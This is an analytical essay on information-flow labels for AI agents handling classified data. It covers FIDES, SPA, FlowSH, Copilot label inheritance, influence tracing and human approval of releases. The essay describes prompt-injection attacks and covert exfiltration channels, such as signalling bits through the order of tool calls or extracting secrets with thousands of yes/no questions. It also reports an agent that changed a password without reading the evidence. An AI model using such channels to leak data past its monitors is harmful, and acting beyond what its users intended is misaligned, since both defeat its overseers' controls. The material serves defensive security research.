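Mixed-level context windows probably already exist, because a Secret network also carries unclassified documents and a model running there can read both kinds. The agency can treat everything the model writes as Secret until somebody reviews it, as it would on any machine that runs at the level of its most sensitive material. It needs a finer rule only when an answer has to leave the network with a lower classification.

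### The floating rule in a conversation

Information-flow control means attaching labels to data and checking them wherever the data move, including through computation. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents. In their basic design, ordinary code around the model stores the conversation so far, along with one label for all of it. Whenever a message arrives, such as a request from the user or the text of a file, the code adds the message to the conversation and updates the label:

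ℓ′ = ℓ ⊔ m

Here ℓ is the context's label before the message, m is the message's own label, and ⊔ is the join. The model's next output gets the label ℓ′ regardless of its content, because the code can't trace precisely which parts of the input affected the output.

This is the CMW's floating rule, with a context window replacing the text editor and a message replacing the file the editor read.

Unlike a CMW's information label, which never blocked anything, the agent's label can block a tool call. In Costa and colleagues' design, the code checks the labels before every call and doesn't run one that would send text to somebody who may not read it. A floating label therefore controls access, which Williams warned about in 1992 because a program can signal through such labels.

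Costa and colleagues accept a similar leak. Their checks cover the text the agent sends, but not what an outsider might learn from which tools it calls and in what order. A planted instruction could make the agent call a harmless tool to signal a 1 and skip the call to signal a 0. To close the gap completely, the system would in effect have to ban any call that might write to a public place after a call that might read a secret. They consider that too restrictive, though an agency worried about Trojan horses might disagree.

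Their labels can also be lists of permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a mixture of the two. Release markings on a CMW worked the same way.

Each piece of data also has a trust label. A mixture is untrusted if any part of it is, and the system can refuse to take important actions, such as making a payment, based on untrusted data. This defends against prompt injection. Most of the published tests are about trust more than secrecy.

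### A Top Secret weather forecast

Suppose an agent opens an Unclassified weather report, a Secret order of battle (a list of an enemy's units and their positions) and a Top Secret LANTERN sensor report. The user then asks whether it will rain tomorrow.

| Step | Label of the new message | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user sets the task | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| The agent opens the weather report | Unclassified | Unclassified |
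| The agent opens the order of battle | Secret | Secret |
| The agent opens the sensor report | Top Secret LANTERN | Top Secret LANTERN |
| The user asks about rain | Unclassified | Top Secret LANTERN |
| The model answers | Top Secret LANTERN | Top Secret LANTERN |

The answer might be "Rain from noon", copied from a public forecast, but only people with a Top Secret clearance and approval for LANTERN may read it. If the user had asked before the agent opened the other two files, the same answer would have been Unclassified.

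A high label on a weather answer is sometimes correct. Suppose the user asks for the main points of a regional forecast, and the model mentions fog in one valley because the LANTERN sensor report shows tanks there. Every word comes from the public forecast, but the choice of valley reveals something from the sensor report. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell whether the sensor report influenced it.

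The user can get an Unclassified answer by starting a new conversation and giving the agent only the weather report, much as a careful analyst on a CMW could open a fresh editor. But Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as public by default, so if a user who has read the sensor report asks about fog in that valley, the secret enters the new conversation labeled as public. This is another instance of Van Vleck's loophole, which labels can't close.

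They can deal with an agent that starts the new conversation itself, for instance by handing the question to a second agent. The question is then the first agent's output, so it is labeled Top Secret LANTERN, and the second agent's context starts at that label. The same should apply to notes the first agent saved, if the system keeps labels on files.

Overlabeled answers would add to a problem the Pentagon already complains about. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, Lawrence (2026) quotes an October memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg blames outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and for "trapping vital data in stovepipes". Feinberg orders a small trial, within six months, of AI tools for classifying information.

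Such tools might eventually propose a lower label for the weather answer. But Lawrence notes that AI could also misclassify material faster than people do, and that an adversary might infer sensitive information by combining separately declassified items. The join can also miss facts that are more sensitive in combination, so both methods still need someone who understands what the documents reveal together.

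### Hiding results from the planning model

The main remedy is to keep sensitive text out of the context window in the first place. Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES that does this, drawing on an earlier design by the software developer Simon Willison. One model plans the work and calls the tools, while a separate model reads the sensitive text:

1. A tool returns a result, such as the sensor report. The code around the planning model compares the result's label with the context label.
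2. If the context label dominates the result's label, the code adds the result to the conversation. Otherwise it stores the result as a variable, together with its label, and shows the planning model only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so an Unclassified date can stay visible while the body of the report is hidden.
3. The planning model can use the variable's name in a later call, for instance to save the report in a folder. The code inserts the real text just before the call and checks that text's label against the destination.
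4. If the task requires somebody to read the text, the planning model sends the variable's name and a question to the separate model, which has no tools. The code stores the answer as another variable. Its label is the join of the context label and the labels of everything the separate model read.
5. The planning model can still open a variable if it has to, and the context label then rises as usual.

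In the weather example, the order of battle and the sensor report become variables and the context label stays Unclassified. The planning model can give an Unclassified answer to the question about rain in the same conversation. If the user asks how the rain will affect the enemy's tanks, the separate model reads all three documents and writes an answer labeled Top Secret LANTERN. The agent can save that answer in a folder for people with LANTERN approval without the planning model reading it.

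An attacker can still fool the separate model by planting an instruction in one of the documents. The model might then write a false or empty summary, but it has no tools for sending anything.

Text is harder to hide from the planning model when the agent's next step depends on it. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an agent must check some emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if it finds one. The planning model gets a yes or no from the separate model and reads only that answer. FIDES can record in the label that the answer is a yes or no, so a site can allow it where it would block free text.

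Limiting answers to yes or no makes sense as a defense against prompt injection, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into a single answer. It protects secrets much less well. Whether a submarine is in port is a yes-or-no question, and the answer may be Top Secret. A planning model under an attacker's control could also ask many questions. At one bit per answer and eight bits per character, it could extract a 3,000-character page with 24,000 questions. Letting even one answer into an Unclassified context is a downgrade that someone with the authority to do so must approve.

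A variable's name can also reveal information. In the examples from Costa and colleagues, each name includes the tool that produced the result, so the name would reveal to the planning model at least that a sensor report exists. In compartmented work, that fact may itself be sensitive, in which case the site would need neutral names.

### Labels that outlast the conversation

Many agents now save results from one task for use in the next. If those results lost their labels when a conversation ended, an agent could later open Top Secret notes as though they were Unclassified.

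*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) stores each result with its label and a short description. On a later request, the planning model receives the description but not the result, and must write a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then follows the labels through the plan. An old result keeps its label when the plan reuses it. If any tool call would send data where its label doesn't allow, the system rejects the whole plan and doesn't let the model try again. If the problem is only in the text shown to the user, the system blanks out the forbidden items and shows the rest.

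The checker also blocks the leak that Costa and colleagues accept. When a plan branches on a secret, every step inside the branch gets the secret's label. A plan to send a public message only if the sensor report mentions tanks would therefore fail the check, even if the message were harmless.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, put labels on the shell, the command line through which an agent can run almost any program. The text of a command doesn't always show which files it will open, so their system, FlowSH, monitors the files and network addresses that the command actually uses. The command's label is the join of four things:

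ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(every file opened) ⊔ ℓ(every network address contacted)

The command's arguments count separately only when they contain hidden variables. Everything the command prints or writes gets the resulting label. FlowSH stores a file's label with the file, where the agent's commands can't change it, so the label survives a new conversation or a restart. If the agent saved a weather summary after reading the sensor report, opening that summary in a new conversation would bring back the Top Secret LANTERN label.

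FlowSH has much the same role as the Selection Manager. It holds back file changes until it has checked them, and it checks each network request before sending it. If either breaks the rules, FlowSH can ask the user to approve it.

FlowSH often assigns labels that are too high. It treats any file a command opens as read in full. It also ignores the order of events within a command, so a file opened at the end raises the label of a file written at the start. If the monitor misses something, the command gets the highest label on the system. The bitwise rule produced the same label creep on a CMW, but in FlowSH the creep starts again from the context label with each new command.

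### What the label checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested their system on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks involving email, travel, banking and Slack, with planted instructions meant to misdirect the agent. Girrens and Wang used AgentDojo too, and also split the tasks into linked requests so that an attack in one could take effect in a later one. Kim and colleagues used 17 office tasks of their own and 89 shell tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark.

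| System and test | Tasks completed without label checks | With label checks | Successful attacks without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, AgentDojo | 84% | 50% | 152 | 0 |
| SPA, AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| SPA, linked requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| FlowSH, office tasks | 94.1% | 58.8% | 100% | 0% |
| FlowSH, Terminal-Bench | 77.9% | 61.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

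The FIDES percentages are unweighted averages over the four AgentDojo environments, and compare an ordinary agent with FIDES. The FlowSH figures are for runs with nobody available to approve exceptions. The systems can't be ranked from the table because they were tested with different models and tasks. But in every row where there were attacks, the checks stopped all or nearly all of them, and in every row the agent's task completion rate was 16 to 35 percentage points lower with the checks on.

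Hidden variables recovered only a small part of that loss in the FIDES tests. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 84% of the tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50%. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16, because o1 made better use of the variables.

However, a better model can't complete a task that requires a forbidden transfer. Kim and colleagues used GPT-6.2 Sol, a current model, and still lost 35 points on the office tasks.

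Hiding text can also lead the planning model to act on too little information. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the transaction amounts but not the descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. AgentDojo counted this as a success, but an analyst might not want an agent to judge a sensor report by its date and length without reading it.

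In the SPA tests, most of the protection came from planning before reading anything. Only four of 949 attacks succeeded without label checks. The checks stopped those four but also cut the task completion rate from 53% to 29%, mainly because many ordinary tasks require the agent to act on outside information. Girrens and Wang used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, which may explain why the completion rate was low even without the checks. At least two of the attacks scored as successes on linked requests despite the checks were scoring errors, since the system had already rejected the plan.

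The attack test for FlowSH was the most demanding, and it set the right standard for software that might be a Trojan horse. Once a planted instruction reached the model, Kim and colleagues let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote. FlowSH still stopped all 40 attacks, so its protection did not depend on the model resisting them.

FlowSH did better when somebody could approve exceptions. With an ideal approver, who refused only the calls that an attack had influenced, it completed 88.2% of the office tasks and needed 1.2 approvals per completed task. A permissive sandbox that required approval for every call it couldn't guarantee was safe completed 96.1%, but needed 6.7 approvals. Because of the checks, a shell command took between 0.4 and 1 second with FlowSH, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the permissive sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

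These results are a poor guide to how much an agency would lose in the weather example, because they depend heavily on trust labels. The FIDES tests hid text only if it was untrusted, regardless of whether it was secret. FlowSH's Terminal-Bench runs began with every task file labeled public.

FlowSH's policy for the office tasks also allowed an agent to send confidential data anywhere, as long as everything it had read was trusted. Without an approver, the agent completed all 15 runs that involved only trusted data, some of it confidential, but only 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted with confidential data. If an agency trusted all three documents in the weather example, that policy would let the agent post the sensor report on a public website.

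A site can remove that permission, but Kim and colleagues expect it would then need more approvals or complete fewer tasks. Under a strict secrecy rule, the loss on tasks that must pass findings to a lower level would probably be larger than the table suggests.

### How Microsoft 365 Copilot labels new documents

Many businesses already have a simple version of the join rule. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, reads an organization's files and can write new ones. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* explains that an organization ranks its labels in one list, for example from Public to Highly Confidential, and that each document can have only one label. When Copilot combines several labeled files, the new document inherits the highest label among them.

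In a ranked list, the highest label is also the join, unless the labels represent compartments. Suppose one label lets only a company's HARBOR team open a file, and another does the same for its LANTERN team. One label has to rank higher. If LANTERN does, a document made from both kinds of file gets only the LANTERN label, and LANTERN staff without HARBOR approval can open it. A CMW would have given the document both compartments. This problem follows from Microsoft's rules and is not a reported failure, but a company that uses labels to separate teams should test for it.

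Copilot's inherited labels can raise a document's existing label but not lower it, just as the CMW's information label only goes up. They replace a lower label even if a person chose it by hand. Microsoft says that if Copilot can't apply the label, perhaps because the document is read-only, it doesn't add the text.

Lowering a label is easier than on a CMW. By default, users must give a reason, which administrators can read later, but Office apps prompt for one only once per session. Encryption can limit who may change a label, but many labels don't apply it.

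The inherited label is only as good as the labels on the sources, and Microsoft lists several that Copilot misses:

| Source | What Copilot misses |
|---|---|
| Teams chats | The label that protects the chat |
| Items in a labeled team or site | The label of the team or site |
| Data from plug-ins | Labels and encryption from the outside source |
| Labeled meeting invitations | The label, if the question concerns only the date, time or recipients |

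Even an important fact from a Teams chat doesn't raise the new document's label. A site that runs FlowSH can instead default to treating any unlabeled file as untrusted and private to the user.

Microsoft's separate agent for Teams channels checks whether the user asking a question has permission to copy from a file, but not whether everyone else in the channel does, so its answer can show the file's contents to people who aren't allowed to open it. Microsoft warns the user about this, and administrators can switch the agent off. The confidentiality rule that Costa and colleagues propose would block such an answer, because it requires every reader of a channel to have permission to read what the agent sends there.

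Copilot can also be too restrictive. In May 2026, a user on Microsoft's support forum reported that Copilot could not open an encrypted file, although the user had followed Microsoft's instructions for allowing this (Mountain Pond, 2026, *Copilot Cannot Open a File Protected with a Sensitivity Label and Encryption*). This is a single report, and a wrong setting may have caused the problem.

Microsoft has extended label inheritance to files that Copilot generates, according to its release notes of July 1, 2026, as reported in Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026). If Copilot can't label a file before the user shares or stores it, the user gets a notice. If the file still goes out, a notice is weaker protection than withholding the text.

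The new label is the highest label in the "referenced" source data. If that leaves out files that Copilot opened earlier in the conversation but did not reference, the rule is narrower than joining the labels of everything in the context. The answer about rain would then keep the weather report's low label, as the user would expect, but the answer that picked out the valley with the tanks would also keep that label.

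## Labelling bytes, paragraphs and tokens

One Top Secret line raises the label of a whole file or context window to Top Secret. If every line had its own label, the lines around it could stay at Secret. MITRE built a workstation that could label every byte, and *Fine Grained Labeling* (Picciotto and Vukelich, 1991) describes it in detail.

The DIA required CMWs to label each file, and every CMW that had passed evaluation by then labelled only whole files. This was awkward for programs that keep material from several levels in one file, such as mail systems, databases and editors that mark individual paragraphs. Their developers had to write their own label checks, so each program needed powerful privileges, and one program's labels were unlikely to work in another. The file also had to keep the label of its most sensitive part, in case a program without such checks opened it.

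### A label for every byte

The prototype moved these checks into the operating system. An authorized user could choose which files got byte labels, and every byte in such a file had a sensitivity label and an information label. When an application used the file, the kernel passed the request to a trusted background program, which checked the labels and returned only the data the application was allowed to read. Applications made the same calls as for any other file, so commercial software could run unmodified.

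Storing a separate label beside every byte would take more room than the text. But neighboring bytes usually have the same labels, so the system stored a list of ranges at the end of the file instead. A short report might have three:

| Bytes | Contents | Sensitivity label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 499 | Description of a port | Secret |
| 500 to 699 | A human source's comment on the port | Top Secret HARBOR |
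| 700 to 999 | Shipping timetable | Secret |

To a program running at Secret, this is an 800-byte file with no gap. If the program reads byte 600, it gets byte 800 of the real file, 100 bytes into the timetable. The system doesn't indicate that it skipped anything, because revealing that a hidden comment exists would itself be a leak.

The rules for each operation were:

| Operation | Effect on the file | Effect on the program's information label |
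|---|---|---|
| Read | Returns the bytes whose sensitivity labels the program's label dominates | Rises to cover every byte returned |
| Write | Overwrites bytes at the program's own level and skips higher ones; fails if lower ones are in the way | None; the new bytes take the program's labels |
| Append | Adds bytes at the end of the file | None; the new bytes take the program's labels |
| Seek | Moves to a position, counting only the bytes the program can see | None |
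| Truncate | Deletes bytes at the program's own level and keeps higher ones; fails if it would delete lower ones | None |

The prototype did not let the Secret program write over the HARBOR comment, although the Bell-LaPadula rules would have allowed it. Otherwise, a program could destroy text without detecting it.

The read rule hides HARBOR bytes from a LANTERN program, but the write rule does not cover incomparable labels like these, where neither is higher than the other. At one point, though, Picciotto and Vukelich describe the code as skipping only bytes with higher labels, which would let the LANTERN program read the HARBOR bytes. This is probably loose wording, but an evaluator would have had to check it.

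Byte labels could tell an analyst much more than a single information label. In an example from Picciotto and Vukelich, a line-counting program counts 20 Unclassified lines, 10,000 Secret lines and 200 Top Secret lines in a document. The analyst might then decide that Secret is the lowest level at which releasing an edited version makes sense. With one label for the whole file, the analyst would know only that it contained something Top Secret.

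### What happened when a program saved the file

Picciotto and Vukelich ran no formal performance tests. In their limited experience, reading was slightly slower than usual and writing was acceptable in moderation, but writing a file one byte at a time, with a different label on each byte, was dramatically slower. The prototype is fair evidence that byte labels can be fast enough for editors and mail, where the computer spends most of its time waiting for a person, despite the popular opinion, which they mention, that such labels never could be.

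Ordinary programs caused more serious problems. An editor reads a file into its own memory, where the text has no labels. Suppose all the text has the sensitivity label Secret, but its information labels range from Unclassified to Secret. The editor's information label rises to Secret as it reads, and when the user saves the file, every byte gets the information label Secret, even if the user changed nothing.

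If someone at Secret shortened the port description and saved the report, the hidden HARBOR comment could also end up beside a different paragraph. Some programs failed. A mail program running at Secret, for example, could show an Unclassified message but could not delete it or handle the resulting error. Picciotto and Vukelich therefore advise against replacing file labels with byte labels everywhere.

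The prototype could also mislabel text after a crash, because it wrote new text to disk immediately but kept the updated list of ranges in memory until the last program using the file closed it. The old ranges would then apply to the new text, and part of a HARBOR sentence might carry a Secret label. Picciotto and Vukelich suggest fixes.

A trusted program could avoid the problem with saving. It could have the system stop each read where the labels changed and report the labels of the data read. With a further privilege, it could keep its own information label from rising. It could then copy a document one range at a time and give each range its original labels.

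This works for copying, but not for computing something new. Suppose a HARBOR paragraph lists three ships in one port, a LANTERN paragraph lists four in another, and the program writes the total, 7. The total depends on both paragraphs, so it needs the join of their labels, Top Secret HARBOR LANTERN. Finer labels on the two paragraphs would not lower the total's label.

### Labels on tokens

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The software around the model could label each input token as precisely as MITRE labelled bytes. Output tokens are harder to label because each one may depend on anything in the context window.

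Most current models are transformers, in which information passes from one token's position to another only through attention, a set of weights for how much each position draws on earlier ones. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if no chain of attention leads from an input to the output, a small change to that input cannot affect the output. But in practice a model gives at least a little weight to every input, so this result almost never rules one out as an influence on the output.

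*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, accepts the join of all the inputs' labels as the only safe assumption for now. It also points out that token boundaries don't show which stretches of text should share a label, and suggests using existing boundaries, such as those between messages or websites.

Agent systems already label units smaller than the context window. Girrens and Wang label each variable in an agent's plan, and Kim and colleagues label a file's contents separately from its name. These labels stay accurate while ordinary code moves the data, as MITRE's byte labels did when a trusted program copied them.

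Finer labels, like the hidden variables in FIDES, help most before the model reads anything. If the port report had paragraph labels, an agent working at Secret could load the description and the timetable without the HARBOR comment, as the 1991 read rule would have allowed, and its answer would stay at Secret.

### Finding the documents that mattered

Researchers have therefore tried to work out which inputs actually influenced an answer, so that the answer needs only their labels. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this by taking documents away:

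1. The model answers the question using all the documents.
2. The software picks a lower label and removes every document above it.
3. It measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer from the remaining documents.
4. If the answer is still nearly as likely, the software tries even lower labels.
5. The model answers again from the documents allowed at the lowest label that passed, and the software releases this new answer.

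Step 3 uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. If the model gives the n tokens of an answer the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

An answer whose tokens all have probability one half has a perplexity of 2. The label passes if removing the documents raises the perplexity by no more than a set tolerance.

Given only the weather report, the model would still be very likely to answer the question about tomorrow's rain with "Rain from noon". It would then answer again from that report, and the new answer would be labelled Unclassified. Costa and colleagues write that their system could support this method, but they leave it out for simplicity.

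Siddiqui and colleagues tested it with Llama-2 models from 2023. One test used invented personal records. Each question came with 14 separately labelled documents, which allowed about 16,000 combinations of labels. The method found exactly the right set of labels for 86% of the questions. When the researchers prompted the models to identify which documents had mattered, the smaller model was right 1.6% of the time and the larger one 12.7%. Newer models might do better, although in a test by Xu and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-8B identified nearly every input as having mattered.

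Another test used pairs of news articles, one trusted and one not. The method lowered 39% to 57% of the labels it could have lowered correctly, but 19% to 30% of the labels it lowered should have stayed as they were. In a third test, with 40 short agent conversations, the method improved on the baseline's label in more than 85% of cases. These two tests were about trust, not secrecy.

### Tracking influence through an agent

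Xu and colleagues' Sightline uses attention instead of removing documents. It records how much each part of the model attends to each input while producing the output. A model may attend closely to text it doesn't use, so a simple statistical model, trained on labeled examples, then estimates whether the output used each input. Sightline sets its threshold on a separate set of examples so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of the real influences.

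The main test used 4,918 pairs of inputs and outputs for each of four models, based on prompts from open-source programs. The researchers also tested Sightline on an agent under attack, using 120 steps from AgentDojo. A check takes 0.2 seconds or less, while one commercial model takes about 13 seconds and costs four cents to judge a single input.

In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) use an agent's log to trace influence after the agent has finished. Their program first searches each outgoing message for exact copies, partial copies or paraphrases of text from an untrusted source. If it finds none, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if neutral text had replaced the source. They tested the program on 400 scenarios, in half of which an untrusted source influenced the agent's action.

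| Test | Influences missed | Unneeded labels removed, or harmless cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, calls from programs | About 1% | 44% to 66% |
| Xu and colleagues, agent under attack | 3.9% | 50% |
| Cai and colleagues, agent scenarios | 6.5% | 92% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the tests count different things. Xu and colleagues chose the 1% target for the first row and a 5% target for the second. Their figures count an influence only if a majority of three commercial models, given the prompt and output, judged that the output visibly reflected the input. An influence that the models could not detect therefore does not count as a miss.

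### A missed influence is a leak

When the CMW's label rose too high, the analyst lost time, but if a system removes a label by mistake, somebody without a clearance may read the secret. Suppose the system has a 1% miss rate and an agent produces 100 outputs that each depend on one secret. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Siddiqui and colleagues have a good reply to this objection, because they don't release the original answer. If their search overlooks an important HARBOR report, the model writes the new answer without that report. The new answer may be worse, but it can't contain HARBOR material. Sightline and Cai and colleagues' system lack this protection. Sightline removes the label from an output that the model wrote after reading the secret, and in Cai and colleagues' system the message has already gone out.

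An average error rate is also poor protection against an attacker who is trying to cause errors. Sightline's guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set its threshold, but an attacker can write text that doesn't resemble them. Xu and colleagues prove that an input can receive almost no attention and still decide the output, so low attention never shows that removing a label is safe. In their Qwen3-8B data, they found no input that had real influence with so little attention, but nobody had designed those prompts to hide such an input.

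Tests that remove one document at a time can miss sources that repeat each other. If two HARBOR reports contain the same fact, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither appears to matter. Cai and colleagues replace sources one at a time, so they could miss such a pair. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid the problem by removing every document above the chosen label at once.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests treating influence as a matter of degree instead. An output's label would estimate how much information the output reveals about each source, rather than only showing whether "HARBOR" applies. A site could then release an answer that reveals almost nothing about the HARBOR report and hold back one that reveals a lot. A related idea is to record the probability that a source influenced the output at all. The paper presents such labels as a research direction and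 doesn't test them.

Neither kind of number is easy to obtain for a single output. Cai and colleagues warn that their judge's self-reported confidence is not a calibrated probability. Sightline's error rate is calibrated, but averaged over many outputs. A system would also have to add up what several outputs reveal, since ten answers that each reveal a little may together reveal the whole fact.

### A summary shaped by a secret it leaves out

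Suppose an agent is writing a summary for Secret readers. One Secret report puts an enemy brigade in the north, and another puts it in the south. The agent has also read a Top Secret HARBOR report, in which a human source says the northern report is a deception. The agent writes that the brigade is in the south and doesn't mention the HARBOR report.

Every fact in the summary comes from a Secret report. But a reader who has seen both reports can tell that the agent had a reason to reject one of them. If the summary reached the enemy, they would learn that somebody had exposed the deception, and might start looking for the source.

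*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a strict guarantee for agent programs, under which secrets can't change the probability of any public result, leaving aside what an observer learns from whether the program finishes. The summary clearly fails this standard, since the probability of "south" might be 50% without the HARBOR report and nearly 100% with it.

The influence methods would handle the summary differently:

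- **Searching for copied text** finds nothing, because the summary contains no HARBOR text.
- **Cai and colleagues' second check** asks the right question, whether the agent would have written the same thing without the report. It caught 37 of 40 cases of this general kind, but only after the agent had acted.
- **Sightline** should count the influence, since its definition includes inputs that determine a selection. But the judges who supply its training examples read the prompt and the output, not what the model would have written without the input. They may overlook an influence this subtle, and Sightline could learn to do the same.
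- **FlowSeal's second model** has a reasonable chance, because Shim and colleagues designed it to notice selective deletions as well as paraphrases, but its judgment can be wrong.

Siddiqui and colleagues' method might miss the HARBOR report's influence on a long summary. Removing the report halves the probability of one word, "south". That raises the perplexity of a five-token answer by 15%, but of a 200-token summary by only about 0.3%, which could easily fall within the tolerance. The model would then write a new summary from the two Secret reports. This protects the source, but the new summary may put the brigade in the north.

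If the method does detect the influence, it keeps the summary at Top Secret HARBOR. Readers cleared only to Secret, who normally get a summary, may infer from its absence that the HARBOR report contradicts what they have. This is a small version of the covert channel that Williams found in floating labels. An agency could close this channel by always writing the Secret summary from Secret sources alone, but then it would not need to search for influence.

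A label that measures information would at least show that something had crossed. If the readers thought the two reports equally likely to be false, the summary reveals one bit by telling them which one is. The public weather forecast reveals zero bits about the HARBOR report if the agent would have copied it anyway. The label would rank the two outputs correctly, but one bit in a page of text looks negligible, and a site that allowed one bit per page would release the summary. Such a limit counts all bits equally, even if one of them exposes a human source.

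## Asking a person to approve each release

When software can't determine which sources influenced an answer, the answer keeps its high label until someone authorized to downgrade it does so. On a CMW that person was the analyst, who used the Selection Manager's dialog to confirm each paste into a lower-labeled window. An agency could put a similar dialog between an agent and the folder that Secret readers can open, but the person clicking OK would know much less about the text than the analyst did.

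### A paste compared with a summary

| | Analyst pasting on a CMW | Person approving an agent's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the data | The analyst, a few seconds earlier | The model, from files the person may never have opened |
| How much there is | Usually a passage the analyst has just read | Anything from one line to a long report |
| Whether the origin is visible | The dialog gave the source window's label and owner | Only if the system recorded which files the agent opened, and a sentence may match none of them |
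| How often the question comes | When the analyst decides to paste | When the agent tries to write, perhaps many times in one task |

When analysts pasted text between labels, they clicked to confirm a choice they had just made, so the dialog only had to catch slips. With an agent, the click may be the first decision a person makes about the text. Someone who approves an agent's summary without reading it has no idea what is in it, whereas an analyst who ignored the dialog's view of the data still knew roughly what it contained.

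No public study seems to have tested how well analysts with security clearances review either kind of release. The studies below cover ordinary computer users who see security warnings and people who supervise coding agents. Analysts have more training and more to lose, so they may do better.

### Warnings that people see every day

People respond less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured it in a field experiment with 102 university students. Every weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps on their own Android phones. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions, such as deleting the user's photos or charging a credit card, were off limits. The students had passed a quiz on these four, and they risked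 losing course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested them.

| Warning design | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changed its appearance each time | 87% | 76% |

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, far fewer than an agent can produce, and they knew the right answer. Some of the decline may have been learning, because the apps were safe and nothing bad happened to students who installed them. A person who approves releases may likewise see no bad results, because they may not hear of a leak for years, if ever. The students' caution partly recovered after a day without warnings, so rotating reviewers might help.

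Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, had people answer the same pop-up dialog repeatedly, then changed some of its text. After more repetition, people were about a third as likely to respond to the change. Delaying when people could dismiss the dialog helped, but only two designs stayed fully effective despite repetition, and both forced people to interact with the changed text. A release dialog might therefore ask the reviewer to enter the summary's new label instead of clicking OK. That should make the reviewer notice the label, but it wouldn't improve their judgment of the summary.

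Habits learned from other dialogs and notifications also affect how people respond to a prompt. Three experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) show that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even ones a person has never seen. They also show that the effect is weaker for warnings that look distinct or require a distinct response. In *Trained to accept?*, a field experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, people seemed to accept a consent dialog out of habits learned from software license agreements.

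People don't ignore every warning, however. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites, but past 33% of warnings about a site's security certificate in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. The warnings about malicious sites were nearly always right, whereas a certificate warning often meant only that a server was misconfigured. This suggests that people pay attention to warnings that are usually justified, although the warnings' designs differed too. Akhawe and Felt also found that users paid less attention where warnings were more frequent, and they note that a person who continues past a warning may have made an informed choice.

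### How often people approve a coding agent's requests

Coding agents write software and run commands on the user's machine. Many of them ask for permission before a command that could do damage, which makes them the closest large-scale counterpart to an agent that asks before releasing a document. Anthropic has published several figures for its own product, Claude Code, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026):

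| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission request, earlier figure | 93% |
| Approved a permission request, August 2026 | 97% |
| Rejected a plan that the agent proposed | 39% |
| Turned on full automatic approval, new users | About 20% of sessions |
| Turned on full automatic approval, after 750 sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Started an interactive session with permission checks off | 25% of sessions |

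*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files partly to weak review by the user. In 80 of those 105, the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in products show one line of raw command text, which gives the user less information than a plan or a preview of the changes.

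A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, because the rate mostly reflects how rare dangerous requests are. If five requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all requests, only slightly less than the 100% approved by someone who never reads them.

OpenAI's figures illustrate this. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model that reviews an agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it may work freely. The reviewing model approved 99.1% of real requests inside the company and refused 90.3% of artificial test requests in which the agent went further than its user wanted. Anthropic's contrast between plans and single commands is similarly ambiguous, since people can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

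Somebody has to plant a bad request and count how many people catch it to measure how carefully people review requests. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a normal request partway through a coding session. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, but missed six that testers had refused.

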